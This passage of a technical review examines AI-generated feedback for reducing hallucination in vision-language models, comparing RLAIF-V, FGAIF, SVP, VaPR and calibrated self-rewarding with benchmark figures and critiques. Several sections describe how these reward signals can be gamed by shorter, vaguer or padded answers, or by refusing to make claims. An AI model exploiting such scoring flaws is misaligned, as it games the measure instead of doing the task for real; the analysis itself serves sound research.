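The score ignores the labeler's confidence. A claim rejected at 51% to 49% counts as much as one rejected at 99% to 1%. Claims also depend on each other. If an answer invents a red mug to the left of a laptop, the splitter may produce separate claims about the mug's existence, colour and position, and a correct labeler rejects all three. An answer that invents one object and describes it in detail can therefore score worse than one that invents two objects without describing them.

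Using open models avoids fees to OpenAI but isn't obviously cheaper. For the 7-billion-parameter model, collecting data on 16,000 instructions took 48 hours on eight A100s (384 GPU-hours), eight times as long as the training. Li and colleagues paid $0.004 per instruction for GPT-4V, and at that rate scoring 16,000 instructions would cost about $64. The open method would match that price only if an A100 cost 17 cents an hour, well below usual rental prices. This comparison is rough because the 48 hours include generating the answers, which the GPT-4V figure leaves out. The stronger reasons to use open labelers are that anyone can rerun them and that they still work when no better model is for sale.

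### Should the score be a count or a proportion?

The scoring rule can change which answer is preferred. Suppose the labeler rejects two of the ten claims in answer A and one of the four in answer B. B wins if the score is the number of rejected claims, but A wins if it is the proportion, since 20% of A's claims are rejected and 25% of B's. If the labeler is right about every claim, A contains eight correct claims and B contains three.

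Yu and colleagues tried both rules. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs that the count produced and with 83.3% of those from the proportion. The trained models differed as well:

| Measure after training | Count | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a false object | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| Object HalBench, object mentions that are false | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| MHumanEval, answers with any hallucination | 41.8% | 53.4% |
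| AMBER, accuracy on yes-or-no questions | 79.9% | 78.1% |

The count is biased towards short answers, because each additional claim can be rejected and none can raise the score. Suppose the labeler rejects each claim with a 20% chance, so that all answers are equally accurate per claim on average. If one answer has five claims and the other ten, the shorter one still scores better in 79% of the pairs where the scores differ. Training on such pairs would teach the model to say less. The proportion doesn't have this bias, but a model can lower its proportion of errors by padding an answer with safe statements, such as that the sky is above the street.

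Some of the count's advantage may come from brevity. Shorter descriptions alone could in principle have halved the share of faulty descriptions, from 27.1% to 13.3%. The share of false mentions fell almost as steeply, and it doesn't rise merely because a description is longer. But a model that names only the most prominent objects would improve on both measures, so neither can show how much brevity contributes. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions doesn't depend on the length of descriptions, and there the count leads by only 1.8 points.

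The advantage in human agreement may also come partly from the standard that people applied. Yu and colleagues built the RefoMB benchmark in the same project, and they measure trustworthiness on it by the number of hallucinations in an answer. Raters who compare two answers by that standard are bound to agree with the count more often than with the proportion.

A later experiment of theirs did show a preference for short answers. They used the reward implied by the trained 12-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 64 answers by LLaVA-1.5, and the chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones. After they normalised the reward for length, the chosen answers were 3.9 words longer. The preference may come from how this reward adds up the probabilities of single words rather than from the labels, so it is only weak evidence against counting claims. Researchers who count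 claims could guard against the problem by pairing only answers with similar numbers of claims.

### How firm are the agreement figures?

Yu and colleagues tested the claim-by-claim step by replacing it with whole-answer grading and changing nothing else. LLaVA-NeXT gave each answer an overall score, using a long prompt with several criteria. They also tried the 12-billion-parameter labeler, and compared the results with pairs from VLFeedback, the dataset GPT-4V labelled for Silkie.

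The percentages are given without sample sizes, but they suggest samples of about 30 pairs. A 96.7% result requires at least 30 pairs, and 96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7% all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 30. The 92.3% for VLFeedback does not, but it fits 24 out of 26. Larger samples such as 60 are possible, though it would be a coincidence if a sample of several hundred gave four such round fractions. The right-hand column of the table shows the 95% confidence interval for each figure, assuming 26 pairs for VLFeedback and 30 for the others.

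| How the pairs were labelled | Human agreement | Inferred count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, 34B labeler | 96.7% | 29 of 30 | 83–99% |
| Claim by claim, 12B labeler | 90.0% | 27 of 30 | 74–97% |
| Whole-answer grading, 34B labeler | 66.7% | 20 of 30 | 49–81% |
| VLFeedback, GPT-4V | 92.3% | 24 of 26 | 76–98% |
| Claim by claim, 34B labeler, proportion | 83.3% | 25 of 30 | 66–93% |

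Although the samples are small, the gap between claim-by-claim labelling and whole-answer grading is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap of that size less than once in a hundred trials. The other gaps could plausibly be due to chance. The two labelers differ by two pairs, and the count and the proportion differ by four, which chance would produce about one time in five. These numbers don't show that an open labeler beats GPT-4V.

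The definition of agreement also inflates every method's score. A pair counts as a success if the raters consider the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so ties count as successes. A labeler that chose at random would be right on all the ties and half of the other pairs. If people saw no difference in a third of the pairs, it would score 66.7%, the same as whole-answer grading. The true share of ties is unknown, but a third is plausible. When Yu and colleagues drew 100 pairs of answers from MMHal-Bench for another purpose, GPT-4 had given both answers the same rating in 34 of them. On RefoMB, where GPT-4 compared the answers directly, it found only nine ties in 100 pairs.

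Each method also selected its own pairs. The answers in VLFeedback come from 12 models, while LLaVA-NeXT compared answers from a single model, which are presumably harder to tell apart. In Li and colleagues' own check of 200 VLFeedback pairs, people agreed with GPT-4V only 76% of the time. The lenient treatment of ties probably explains part of the gap between this and 92.3%, and the raters may also have applied different criteria.

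The results after training are therefore better evidence than the agreement figures. Yu and colleagues found that training on claim-by-claim labels led to less hallucination than training on whole-answer grades from the same labeler, both in descriptions and on yes-or-no questions. Claim-by-claim labels also led to better results than the same amount of data from VLFeedback, but that comparison is confounded because the trained model wrote the answers in Yu and colleagues' dataset, while other models wrote most of those in VLFeedback.

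### What a claim count cannot see

The labeler checks only the claims an answer makes, so omissions don't lower the score. If the question is whether a street is safe to cross, an answer that fails to mention an approaching car can still get a perfect score. An answer with no factual claims, such as "I can't tell from this picture", also gets the best possible score of zero and ranks above any answer with even one rejected claim. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the trained model gives such answers, since only answers it has sampled can be preferred.

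The count also does not measure usefulness or tone. It gives the same weight to misidentifying the brand of a parked car as to misreading a medicine label, although the medicine label matters far more to the person asking. Because the splitter removes opinions and subjective statements, it discards most of the answer when someone asks what mood a photograph conveys. Rude and polite answers that state the same facts get the same score.

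The method only partly suits reasoning. The splitter can extract an argument's conclusion as a claim, but the labeler then has to judge it with a single word, without seeing the steps. It might check "the shop is closed" by looking for a sign in the window, but saying whether the solution to an equation on a blackboard is correct is hardly easier than solving the equation. Yu and colleagues still hope to collect feedback for logical reasoning and complex tasks, among other things.

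A judge that sees the whole pair can partly address this. Alqahtani and colleagues prompted their closed models to check whether the preferred answer removes the hallucination and keeps the essential content that the image supports. This directly guards against rewarding omission, but it requires the kind of overall judgement at which LLaVA-NeXT did poorly. They also stress that a judge's approval does not establish truth.

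### Separate scores for objects, attributes and relations

FGAIF, which appeared a month before RLAIF-V, also checks single facts, but it records each error's location and type. ChatGPT splits an answer into parts of sentences and extracts three kinds of facts from each part: which objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to each other. LLaVA-1.5 checks every fact against the image. A part gets one mark for object errors if any of its object facts is wrong, and the same rule applies to attributes and relations. The invented mug therefore adds at most one mark of each kind to a part, however many details that part gives about it.

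Jing and Du don't turn these marks into preference pairs. They train three reward models to predict them, one for each kind of error, and then use PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from LLaVA-RLHF. The reward arrives during the answer, at the last token $T_i$ of each part $i$:

$$r_t = -\sum_{l \in \{\text{obj},\,\text{att},\,\text{rel}\}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(t = T_i)\, w_l\, r_l^{\,i}$$

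Here $r_l^{\,i}$ is the predicted error of kind $l$ in part $i$, and $w_l$ is the weight on that kind. The penalty therefore comes right after the faulty words, whereas a preference pair only indicates that something in the whole answer was worse. As with RLAIF-V's count, correct statements add no reward, so stopping early is the safest way to avoid a penalty.

On MMHal-Bench, 36% of answers contained a hallucination with the full method, compared with 60% when Jing and Du instead trained a single overall reward model on AI labels, and 67% without any reinforcement learning. Removing the object rewards raised the rate to 56%, more than removing those for attributes (45%) or relations (44%). The full method both separates the kinds of error and locates them, so the comparison with the single reward model doesn't show which of the two helps.

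The effect on free descriptions was much smaller. The share with a false object fell from 22.0% for the original LLaVA to 6.2% for the finished model, but the version without reinforcement learning was already at 7.0%, so AI feedback accounts for only 0.8 percentage points of the improvement. The average length of the descriptions also fell, from 216 to 60, and Jing and Du warn that these metrics favour models with short answers because they don't measure what an answer leaves out.

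FGAIF is not fully open, since it needs ChatGPT to extract the facts. But that step doesn't require seeing the image, and Yu and colleagues used a small open model for it. In both projects, an open vision-language model performs every step that does require seeing the image.

### Checking with an object detector

The checker can be a grounding model instead of a vision-language model. A grounding model takes a text and an image and draws a box around each thing in the image that the text names. Giannone and colleagues at Amazon use one in their method, Sampling-based Visual Projection (SVP). LLaVA first describes an image, the grounding model locates the objects in the description, and LLaVA describes the image again with the objects' names and coordinates in its prompt. SVP does this repeatedly for each of 1,000 images. The highest-scoring descriptions then become training examples, without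 the coordinates.

The score compares how probable a description $z$ is for LLaVA with the grounding information $g$ and without it, where $c$ is the image and the prompt:

$$S(z) \propto \log q(z \mid c, g) - \log p_\theta(z \mid c)$$

If LLaVA alone would describe a circle as below a rhomboid, but correctly describes it as above when given the coordinates, the corrected description scores high. Training therefore concentrates on what the grounding model changed. But the score measures the size of the change, so a false description caused by a wrong box can score just as high.

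SVP uses feedback from a model but no preference pairs, so it is not preference learning. It raised the POPE F1 score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 from 86.7 to 88.3. Recall, the share of objects in the picture that the model confirms when asked, rose from 79.6% to 84.2%, so the model did not learn to say less. Selection seems essential, because training on descriptions with grounding but without scoring reached 86.9, slightly below the 87.2 from training on LLaVA's own descriptions with no feedback.

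Giannone and colleagues also compared SVP with DPO on another model, LLaVA-OneVision. SVP used about 2,000 examples, while DPO used more than 9,400. SVP did better on image captions and science questions, but DPO was slightly ahead on POPE, at 86.2 against 85.8. They concede that SVP depends on the grounding model's quality and may not help when location is irrelevant or the question needs specialised knowledge.

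The more recent *HII-DPO* (2026) uses a detector to label preference pairs. The trained model describes counterfactual images designed to induce hallucinations. If GroundingDINO, an open grounding model, fails to find an object that an answer names, that answer becomes the rejected one. The two answers in a pair are identical until one sentence, where the preferred answer is accurate and the rejected one names something that isn't there. This removes most of the reward for brevity, because the text before the error is the same in both answers. However, the check is narrower than RLAIF-V's, since the detector looks for physical objects and can't catch errors such as a misread clock.

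*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) keeps the verification step but drops the ranking. Its method, AVES-DPO, checks an answer for hallucinations, has the model being trained correct it, and builds the preference pairs from the corrected answers. The paper reports that the model learns more efficiently from these pairs than from answers written by proprietary models.

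## Why does it matter how the compared answers are produced?

A preferred answer usually differs from the rejected one in more than accuracy. It may also be shorter, use different stock phrases or come from a different model. If the same difference recurs in many pairs, training can teach the model that difference instead of accuracy. This confounding can occur even when every label is correct.

A labeler might compare two captions for a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a blue sofa. The first is "A brown dog is asleep on a blue sofa", and the second is "The image depicts a cozy living room, where a brown dog is asleep on a red sofa, creating a relaxed atmosphere." The labeler prefers the first because the sofa is blue. But the first caption is also less than half as long, and it lacks the opening formula and the remark about the atmosphere. A model trained on many pairs like this could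 learn to look at colours, or it could learn to write short captions. If the rejected caption were "A brown dog is asleep on a red sofa", the captions would differ only in the sofa's colour, so the model could learn only from that difference.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues write the difference between two answers as a sum:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is what people prefer, such as accuracy; $Y_s$ is the shallow features that happen to correlate with the label; and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. Random variation only slows learning, but shallow features persist however many pairs there are, as do a labeler's systematic errors.

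DPO is prone to learning from phrasing more than from facts because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in an answer, whatever they are about. A phrase such as "The image depicts" may distinguish the two answers in thousands of pairs, while the colour of one sofa matters in only one. Once the model can use such phrases to tell the answers apart in most pairs, the loss is low and those pairs have little further effect, so the model learns less from the facts in them.

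### How well can style alone predict the label?

The size of the problem is easiest to calculate when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied this case with text-only models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They paired each answer from a large model with one from a smaller model of the same family and always marked the large model's answer as preferred, so they needed no labeler.

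Suppose a feature $f$, such as a bulleted list, appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the other model's. Someone who sees only this feature, and tosses a coin when it doesn't separate the two answers, picks the preferred one with probability

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big|$$

Suppose one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If the first uses lists in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, picking the answer with a list, and choosing at random when both or neither have one, finds the preferred answer 85% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't fix this. The overall rates of list use can also hide the problem. If the preferred model uses more lists than the other in maths and fewer in programming, the two gaps may cancel out across the dataset,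 but the model being trained can still exploit each one within its subject.

Curci and colleagues took a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a model judge, and made new versions in which the answers to the same instructions came from a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, by 4.8 percentage points on four tests, while training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet across their experiments, models learned to tell preferred from rejected answers much more reliably on the single-pair data, so what they learned from it was of little use on the tests.

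Length was part of the reason for the poor results. In pairs from two Gemma models, the preferred answer was longer 87% of the time, with a median difference of 723 characters. Pairs from OLMo models hardly differed in length but still gave poor results, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting, such as bold type and hash marks, in answers to maths problems. A simple classifier given only these features ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

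The evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and train again. To test whether more variety helps, they drew the answers from nine models, still without a judge. Average gains increased for three of the four models they trained, for instance from 0.82% to 2.00% for Gemma2-2B, but remained well below those from the original data. Some of the original data's advantage presumably comes from its judge.

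Li and colleagues' student, which copied GPT-4V's detailed manner when GPT-4V's answer always won, is a similar case with images.

### One model, one input, different random seeds

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues generate all the compared answers with the model being trained, so an answer's source cannot reveal its label. In this method, which they call the deconfounded strategy, they give the model the same image and question several times and change only the random seed. The decoding settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word, stay the same. Because the model picks each word at random according to its probability, one run may produce "a blue sofa" and another "a red sofa".

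Both answers then come from a model with the same tendencies, so before labeling, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal for every feature, and no feature predicts which answer will be preferred. The labeler's choices can change that. The labeler in *RLAIF-V* counts rejected claims, so the preferred answers are shorter on average. A labeler that favours more informative answers would have the opposite effect.

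Yu and colleagues therefore drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average difference in length is less than one word. However, this filter matches only the average lengths. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, measured the published RLAIF-V pairs and found a typical difference of 15 tokens. The preferred answer was longer in 45% of the pairs, by 17 tokens on average, and shorter in the rest, by 14 on average, so the differences almost exactly cancel out.

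Even after the filter, other features can still correlate with the label. Of two equally long answers, the vaguer one has an advantage, because a labeler is less likely to reject "a vehicle" than "a red delivery van". Drawing both answers from one model doesn't prevent this, since a single model can write both vague and specific answers. Similarly, Curci and colleagues concede that if a stylistic feature tends to accompany quality, adding more models to their pool doesn't remove the correlation.

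### What the main experiment shows

Yu and colleagues tested deconfounded sampling on the instructions from the RLHF-V dataset, with LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) as the trained model. In one version, LLaVA-1.5 wrote both answers and LLaVA-NeXT labelled them. In another, they replaced the preferred answers with answers human annotators had corrected for RLHF-V. They also trained on the original RLHF-V pairs. The table shows their results, with Object HalBench scores in the two middle columns.

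| Training pairs | Descriptions with a false object | Object mentions that are false | AMBER accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA-1.5) | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5 / 77.7 |
| Both answers from LLaVA-1.5, AI labels | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1 / 86.1 |
| Preferred answer human-corrected, rejected answer from LLaVA-1.5 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3 / 83.0 |
| Original RLHF-V pairs | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4 / 84.6 |

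Replacing the preferred answers with human-corrected ones more than doubled the share of faulty descriptions, although Yu and colleagues say it made the feedback more precise and the answers better. AMBER accuracy fell to the level of the untrained model. F1 remained higher than before training, but because accuracy was unchanged, the higher F1 reflects a shift towards one of the two answers, yes or no, rather than better judgement. Yu and colleagues suspect that the human-corrected answers introduced shallow patterns into the data.

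That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The RLHF-V annotators only corrected the faulty parts of a model's answer, so the two answers in each original pair have almost the same style. Those pairs are about as free of confounding as pairs can be, and yet training on them produced slightly more faulty descriptions than training on the mixed pairs. (The difference of 2.8 points is about eight descriptions if the test used the usual 300, so it may be chance.)

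LLaVA-1.5 didn't write the preferred answers in either the mixed pairs or the original pairs. The first 1,400 prompts in RLHF-V had answers from a model called Muffin. The published dataset evidently grew later, and Yu and colleagues found answers from five models in it, none of them LLaVA-1.5. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the answers, LLaVA 1.0 wrote 28.8%, and Zephyr_MM, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the remaining third.

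The human-corrected answers are therefore off-policy as well as different in style. DPO has trouble teaching answers that the trained model is unlikely to give, which is the problem OPA-DPO tries to solve. This could explain the Object HalBench results without any confounding. The AMBER accuracy is better evidence that confounding does harm, since the mixed pairs did 3.1 points worse than the original ones.

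Off-policy pairs can still help. Yu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 and three other models on pairs that were off-policy for them, but in which both answers came from a single model, OmniLMM, which also labelled them. Hallucination fell in all four, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself.

Yu and colleagues suggest another reason why the RLHF-V data suited LLaVA-1.5 poorly, which is that LLaVA-1.5 makes different kinds of errors. They compared models' scores on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5's strengths and weaknesses correlated at 0.81 with OmniLMM's, but at -0.09 with Muffin's and -0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's. These figures are very uncertain because there are only eight question types. A correlation of -0.09, for example, is compatible with true values from about -0.75 to 0.66.

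The experiment therefore can't show whether AI labels are better than human ones. The result was better with the AI-labeled dataset (10.1% versus 28.5%), but the two datasets differ in more than whether the labeler was human. They also differ in who wrote the answers, which errors the answers contain and what the labeler did. LLaVA-NeXT chose between finished answers, while the RLHF-V annotators wrote corrections.

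A fair comparison would start with pairs of answers sampled from LLaVA-1.5. People and LLaVA-NeXT would label the same pairs, and two copies of LLaVA-1.5 would train on the two sets of labels with the same loss. Researchers would have to match the answers for length before labelling, because the filter in *RLAIF-V* depends on which answer is preferred and could drop different pairs for the two labelers. They would also need many pairs, because if the labelers agreed on 90% of 4,000 pairs, the two training sets would differ in only 400. Comparing AI labels with human corrections would instead require annotators to correct LLaVA-1.5's own answers.

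### Making the worse answer on purpose

Researchers can also do without a labeler by constructing pairs in which they know which answer is worse. Yu and colleagues call two such methods, HA-DPO (2023) and POVID (2024), rule-based because they create the contrast by distorting the image or editing an answer. In HA-DPO, the method from *Beyond Hallucinations*, GPT-4 rewrites both answers in a consistent style. POVID has GPT-4V produce a faulty version of an existing training answer.

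In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, POVID and HA-DPO reduced hallucination in free descriptions much less than RLAIF-V did. LLaVA-1.5 named a false object in 54.5% of its descriptions before training, 48.1% after POVID, 39.9% after HA-DPO, and 10.5% after the full RLAIF-V procedure with four rounds of feedback. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, however, POVID reached 82.9% accuracy and RLAIF-V only 76.8%. POVID may help less with descriptions because its faulty answers contain errors that LLaVA-1.5 would rarely make in its own descriptions, so training the model to avoid them changes little. The methods can also complement each other, since adding HA-DPO's pairs to RLAIF-V's reduced hallucination further.

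Wadhawan and colleagues argue that pairs like POVID's are too easy to tell apart. During DPO training on POVID's data, the model soon ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, meaning that its implied reward was higher for the preferred answer. This suggests that it was relying on length and style, as in the experiments with text-only models. In SIMA, by contrast, a model compares its own most likely answer with a randomly sampled one. The two were often nearly the same, and 20% of the pairs were duplicates. The model learns nothing from a duplicate because its two terms in the DPO loss cancel out. The share of correctly ranked pairs stayed around 50%, so sampling from one model is not enough if the answers don't differ in accuracy.

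In their own dataset, VaPR, Wadhawan and colleagues tried to make each rejected answer differ from the preferred one by a single error. They took the preferred answers from LLaVA's training data and had GPT-4o insert an error that fits the question. For example, GPT-4o changed the number of planes in "There are four planes visible in the image" to six. A less careful edit might add that each plane leaves a white trail, which makes the answer longer, or rephrase it as "Five planes can be seen in the image", which changes the style.

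GPT-4o needs only the text to make the edits, so it doesn't have to interpret the picture. Its instructions vary with the type of question, such as colour, counting or position, because general instructions often led to irrelevant changes and extra words. For colours, counts and descriptions, a regularly updated list bans the replacements that GPT-4o has used most often. The dataset has 30,000 pairs and cost about $300 to generate. Three annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 500 pairs and found that 97% had the intended kind of rejected answer.

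The next table compares four datasets as measured by Wadhawan and colleagues. The last column gives the average number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Preferred answer is longer | Average difference in length | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 21% of pairs | 3 tokens | 6 |
| POVID | 24% of pairs | 16 tokens | 30 |
| HA-DPO | 41% of pairs | 18 tokens | 49 |
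| RLAIF-V | 45% of pairs | 15 tokens | 62 |

Wadhawan and colleagues use the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as a measure of difference in style. RLAIF-V needs the most edits of the four, although one model wrote both answers with the same settings. But the number of edits doesn't distinguish random variation in wording from a shallow feature that correlates with the preference label. Two answers from one model can share hardly any phrases even when no such feature marks the preferred one. Random differences may slow learning, but they don't necessarily teach the model the wrong thing. The number of edits also rises with length, and for answers of up to 100 tokens RLAIF-V needs about as many as POVID (17 and 16).

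Training on VaPR improved scores on ten benchmarks by an average of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are relative gains, so benchmarks with low starting scores count for more. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, three of the ten benchmarks account for about three quarters of the average gain. The newest models gained the least, which Wadhawan and colleagues attribute to their being stronger to begin with. LLaVA may also have gained more because the preferred answers came from its own training data.

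The improvement came from comparing the two answers. When Wadhawan and colleagues trained the models to imitate VaPR's preferred answers without the rejected versions, average performance fell for every model family. Pairs edited by the open model Qwen3-32B achieved 99% of the performance of those edited by GPT-4o, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

However, VaPR did little to reduce object hallucination. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 7B went from 85.9 to 85.4 and the 13B version from 86.0 to 86.3. The published RLAIF-V model scored much lower, at 78.9, even though it hallucinates far less in free descriptions. It may have become too likely to answer that an object is absent.

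Careful editing can also reveal which answer is preferred. In one VaPR pair, the preferred answer says that the couches in a living room are black, and the rejected one says that they are orange. A model could guess the right answer without looking at the picture, because black couches are more common. The ban on frequently used replacements probably makes odd colours more likely. Training on many such pairs could reward a model for saying what is typical, which is one cause of hallucination. A classifier like the one Curci and colleagues used, but given the full text and not the image, could measure how often such guesses succeed.

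## Does repeating the cycle of feedback and training improve the feedback?

A preference pair records a mistake the model made at one point in its training. Suppose LLaVA often invents a handbag next to people on benches, and the labeler rejects those answers. After some training, LLaVA stops inventing handbags, so further training on those pairs does little. It may still call the bench a sofa, but few pairs will contain that mistake if LLaVA rarely made it when they were collected.

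DPO adds to the problem, because a pair has less effect once the model ranks its two answers correctly. The loss also compares only the two answers in the pair, so if training makes both less likely, some other, unlabeled answer becomes more likely. As training continues, the gap grows between the model's current answers and those in its training data. Yu and colleagues call this distribution shift, and RLAIF-V counters it by collecting new pairs several times.

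### New answers for the same labeler

RLAIF-V repeats these steps four times:

1. Take a new set of 4,000 instructions with images.
2. Sample several answers to each from the current version of the trained model.
3. Have the labeler check the answers claim by claim, and form at most two preference pairs per instruction.
4. Train the current version on these pairs with DPO for four passes. The result is the current version for the next round.

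A round has up to 4,000 training steps with batches of eight pairs, so this procedure only approximates on-policy training, which would use fresh answers at every step. Collecting new data more often would add a lot of computing time. Data collection already took 48 of the 54 hours of computing for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50 of the 58 hours for the 12-billion-parameter one.

Yu and colleagues compared the loop with ordinary DPO on fixed data, using the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM. The model soon stopped improving with ordinary DPO, but with the loop it kept hallucinating fewer objects and winning more comparisons with GPT-4V. They show this as curves and give no table of results by round. After the last round, 3.3% of OmniLMM's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a false object, down from 12.2%.

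The labeler never changes in this procedure. Even when OmniLMM labels its own answers, the original model does the labeling and training updates only a copy. The labels become more relevant to the model's current mistakes, but the labeler gets no better at finding them.

The AI labeler may become less accurate as the cycle repeats. Suppose the model makes 100 false claims and the labeler can recognise 80 of them. If training removes 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the labeler can recognise only 20 of the 40 that remain. The model also produces fewer usable preference pairs as it improves, because two answers get the same score when the labeler rejects no claims in either.

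How much training can improve a model depends on the labeler. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on claim-by-claim labels from three models. After training, 39.5% of its descriptions still mentioned an object that wasn't in the image when LLaVA-1.5 was its own labeler, compared with 33.0% when the labeler was OmniLMM and 20.6% when it was LLaVA-NeXT. More rounds with a weak labeler might not close that gap, which is a reason to try improving the labeler as well.

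### Choosing among answers with the trained model's own reward

DPO produces a scorer as a by-product, because the log-ratio in its loss serves as an answer's reward. The trained model can therefore generate $N$ answers, score each one and return the best, with no labeler and no further training. Yu and colleagues use this form of the score:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

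Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Without the division by $|y|$, length would distort the choice. If a 20-token answer averages -0.05 per token and a 40-token answer averages -0.04, the sums are -1.0 and -1.6, so the shorter answer would be chosen although its average is worse. In the experiment with 64 answers by LLaVA-1.5, averaging replaced the preference for short answers with a weaker preference for long ones.

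The table shows how much selection added to the finished RLAIF-V models' scores on RefoMB. GPT-4 used a detailed written description of each picture to judge whether the model's answer or GPT-4V's was more trustworthy, and which was better overall.

| Model and questions | More trustworthy than GPT-4V | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 99 development questions | 47.2% → 55.7% | 22.5% → 24.4% |
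| 7B, 261 test questions | 44.4% → 48.7% | 18.2% → 18.8% |
| 12B, 99 development questions | 58.1% → 62.9% | 28.3% → 30.3% |
| 12B, 261 test questions | 54.8% → 56.9% | 25.9% → 25.2% |

Selection made answers somewhat more trustworthy but hardly better overall, as one would expect from a reward learned from counts of false claims. The gains were about half as large on the test questions as on the development questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest gain on the development questions was in reasoning about relations, from 42.0% to 63.4%, but only 14 of those questions were in that category. On the 38 test questions of the same kind, the rate fell slightly, from 39.5% to 38.2%. Selection also adds computation to every answer, since generating 64 candidates takes roughly 64 times as much computation as generating one.

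### A self-score with a fixed check on the image

The simplest way to let the labeler improve is to label each round with the latest version of the trained model. The danger is that the model scores highly whatever it already tends to generate. If it tends to mention a clock when describing living rooms, it will also rate a sentence about a clock as plausible when it grades its own answers. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) combines the model's own score with a second one that does not change between rounds.

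The method builds answers sentence by sentence. At each step LLaVA-1.5 proposes several next sentences, and each sentence $s$ receives the reward

$$R(s) = \lambda\, R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\, R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the probability LLaVA gives the sentence, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Short, predictable sentences score higher. If every token has a probability of 80%, a 10-token sentence scores 0.11 and a 20-token sentence 0.01. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence fits the image. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, converts the sentence and the image into vectors, and $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the image score gets most of the weight.

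(On these scales the image score would swamp the other at almost any $\lambda$. The average rewards that Zhou and colleagues report are close to 0.5, which suggests that their code rescales the scores first.)

The search continues from both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring sentences. The complete answer with the highest total score becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. DPO then trains LLaVA on these pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference. Every round uses the same roughly 13,000 prompts and images.

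CLIP does not change during training, so a given sentence about a given picture has the same image score in round five as in round one. LLaVA can become more confident about the clock without raising that score. However, the check is not fully independent, because LLaVA-1.5 processes images with a CLIP encoder and Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a matching one for the score. LLaVA and the image score may therefore both miss a detail that this kind of encoder fails to capture.

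The results support giving the image a large weight. After three rounds, 40.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions contained a false object with $\lambda = 0.1$, 28.2% with 0.5 and 21.0% with 0.9. But using the image score and the self-score together worked better than using either alone. The model's average across all the benchmarks was 66.6 before this training, 67.5 after training with the image score alone, 68.5 with the self-score alone and 72.4 with both. The image score alone may have helped less because CLIP gives high scores to sentences that list things in the picture, whether or not they answer the question.

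Zhou and colleagues also tried plain self-rewarding, in which LLaVA picks the better of two sampled answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced false objects nearly as well as the calibrated method, leaving them in 24.0% of descriptions. But it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 61.2, while the calibrated method raised it to 71.1. The difference in false objects was larger with 13 billion parameters, where they appeared in 37.0% of descriptions after plain self-rewarding and 28.0% after the calibrated method.

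The next table gives the calibrated method's results by round. The average covers all the benchmarks on a 100-point scale.

| Round | 7B, descriptions with a false object | 7B, average score | 13B, descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 66.6 | 48.3% |
| 1 | 26.6% | 71.0 | 36.0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 71.7 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 72.1 | 28.0% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 72.2 | 27.4% |
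| 5 | 18.3% | 72.4 | 28.0% |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the 7-billion-parameter model's average gain, and the last two rounds together add 0.3 points. The larger model's descriptions grew from 90 to 102 words, so shorter descriptions can't explain its fall in hallucination. The plateau may have come earlier because each round reused the same prompts, whereas RLAIF-V uses new instructions each time.

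Zhou and colleagues also report that the preferred and rejected answers become more alike after the first round. The average difference in reward fell from 0.033 to 0.025 and then stayed about the same. They regard the closer pairs as harder and therefore more instructive. Closer pairs are also easier to mislabel, because a small error in either score can reverse the preference.

### A judge that trains on its own judgements

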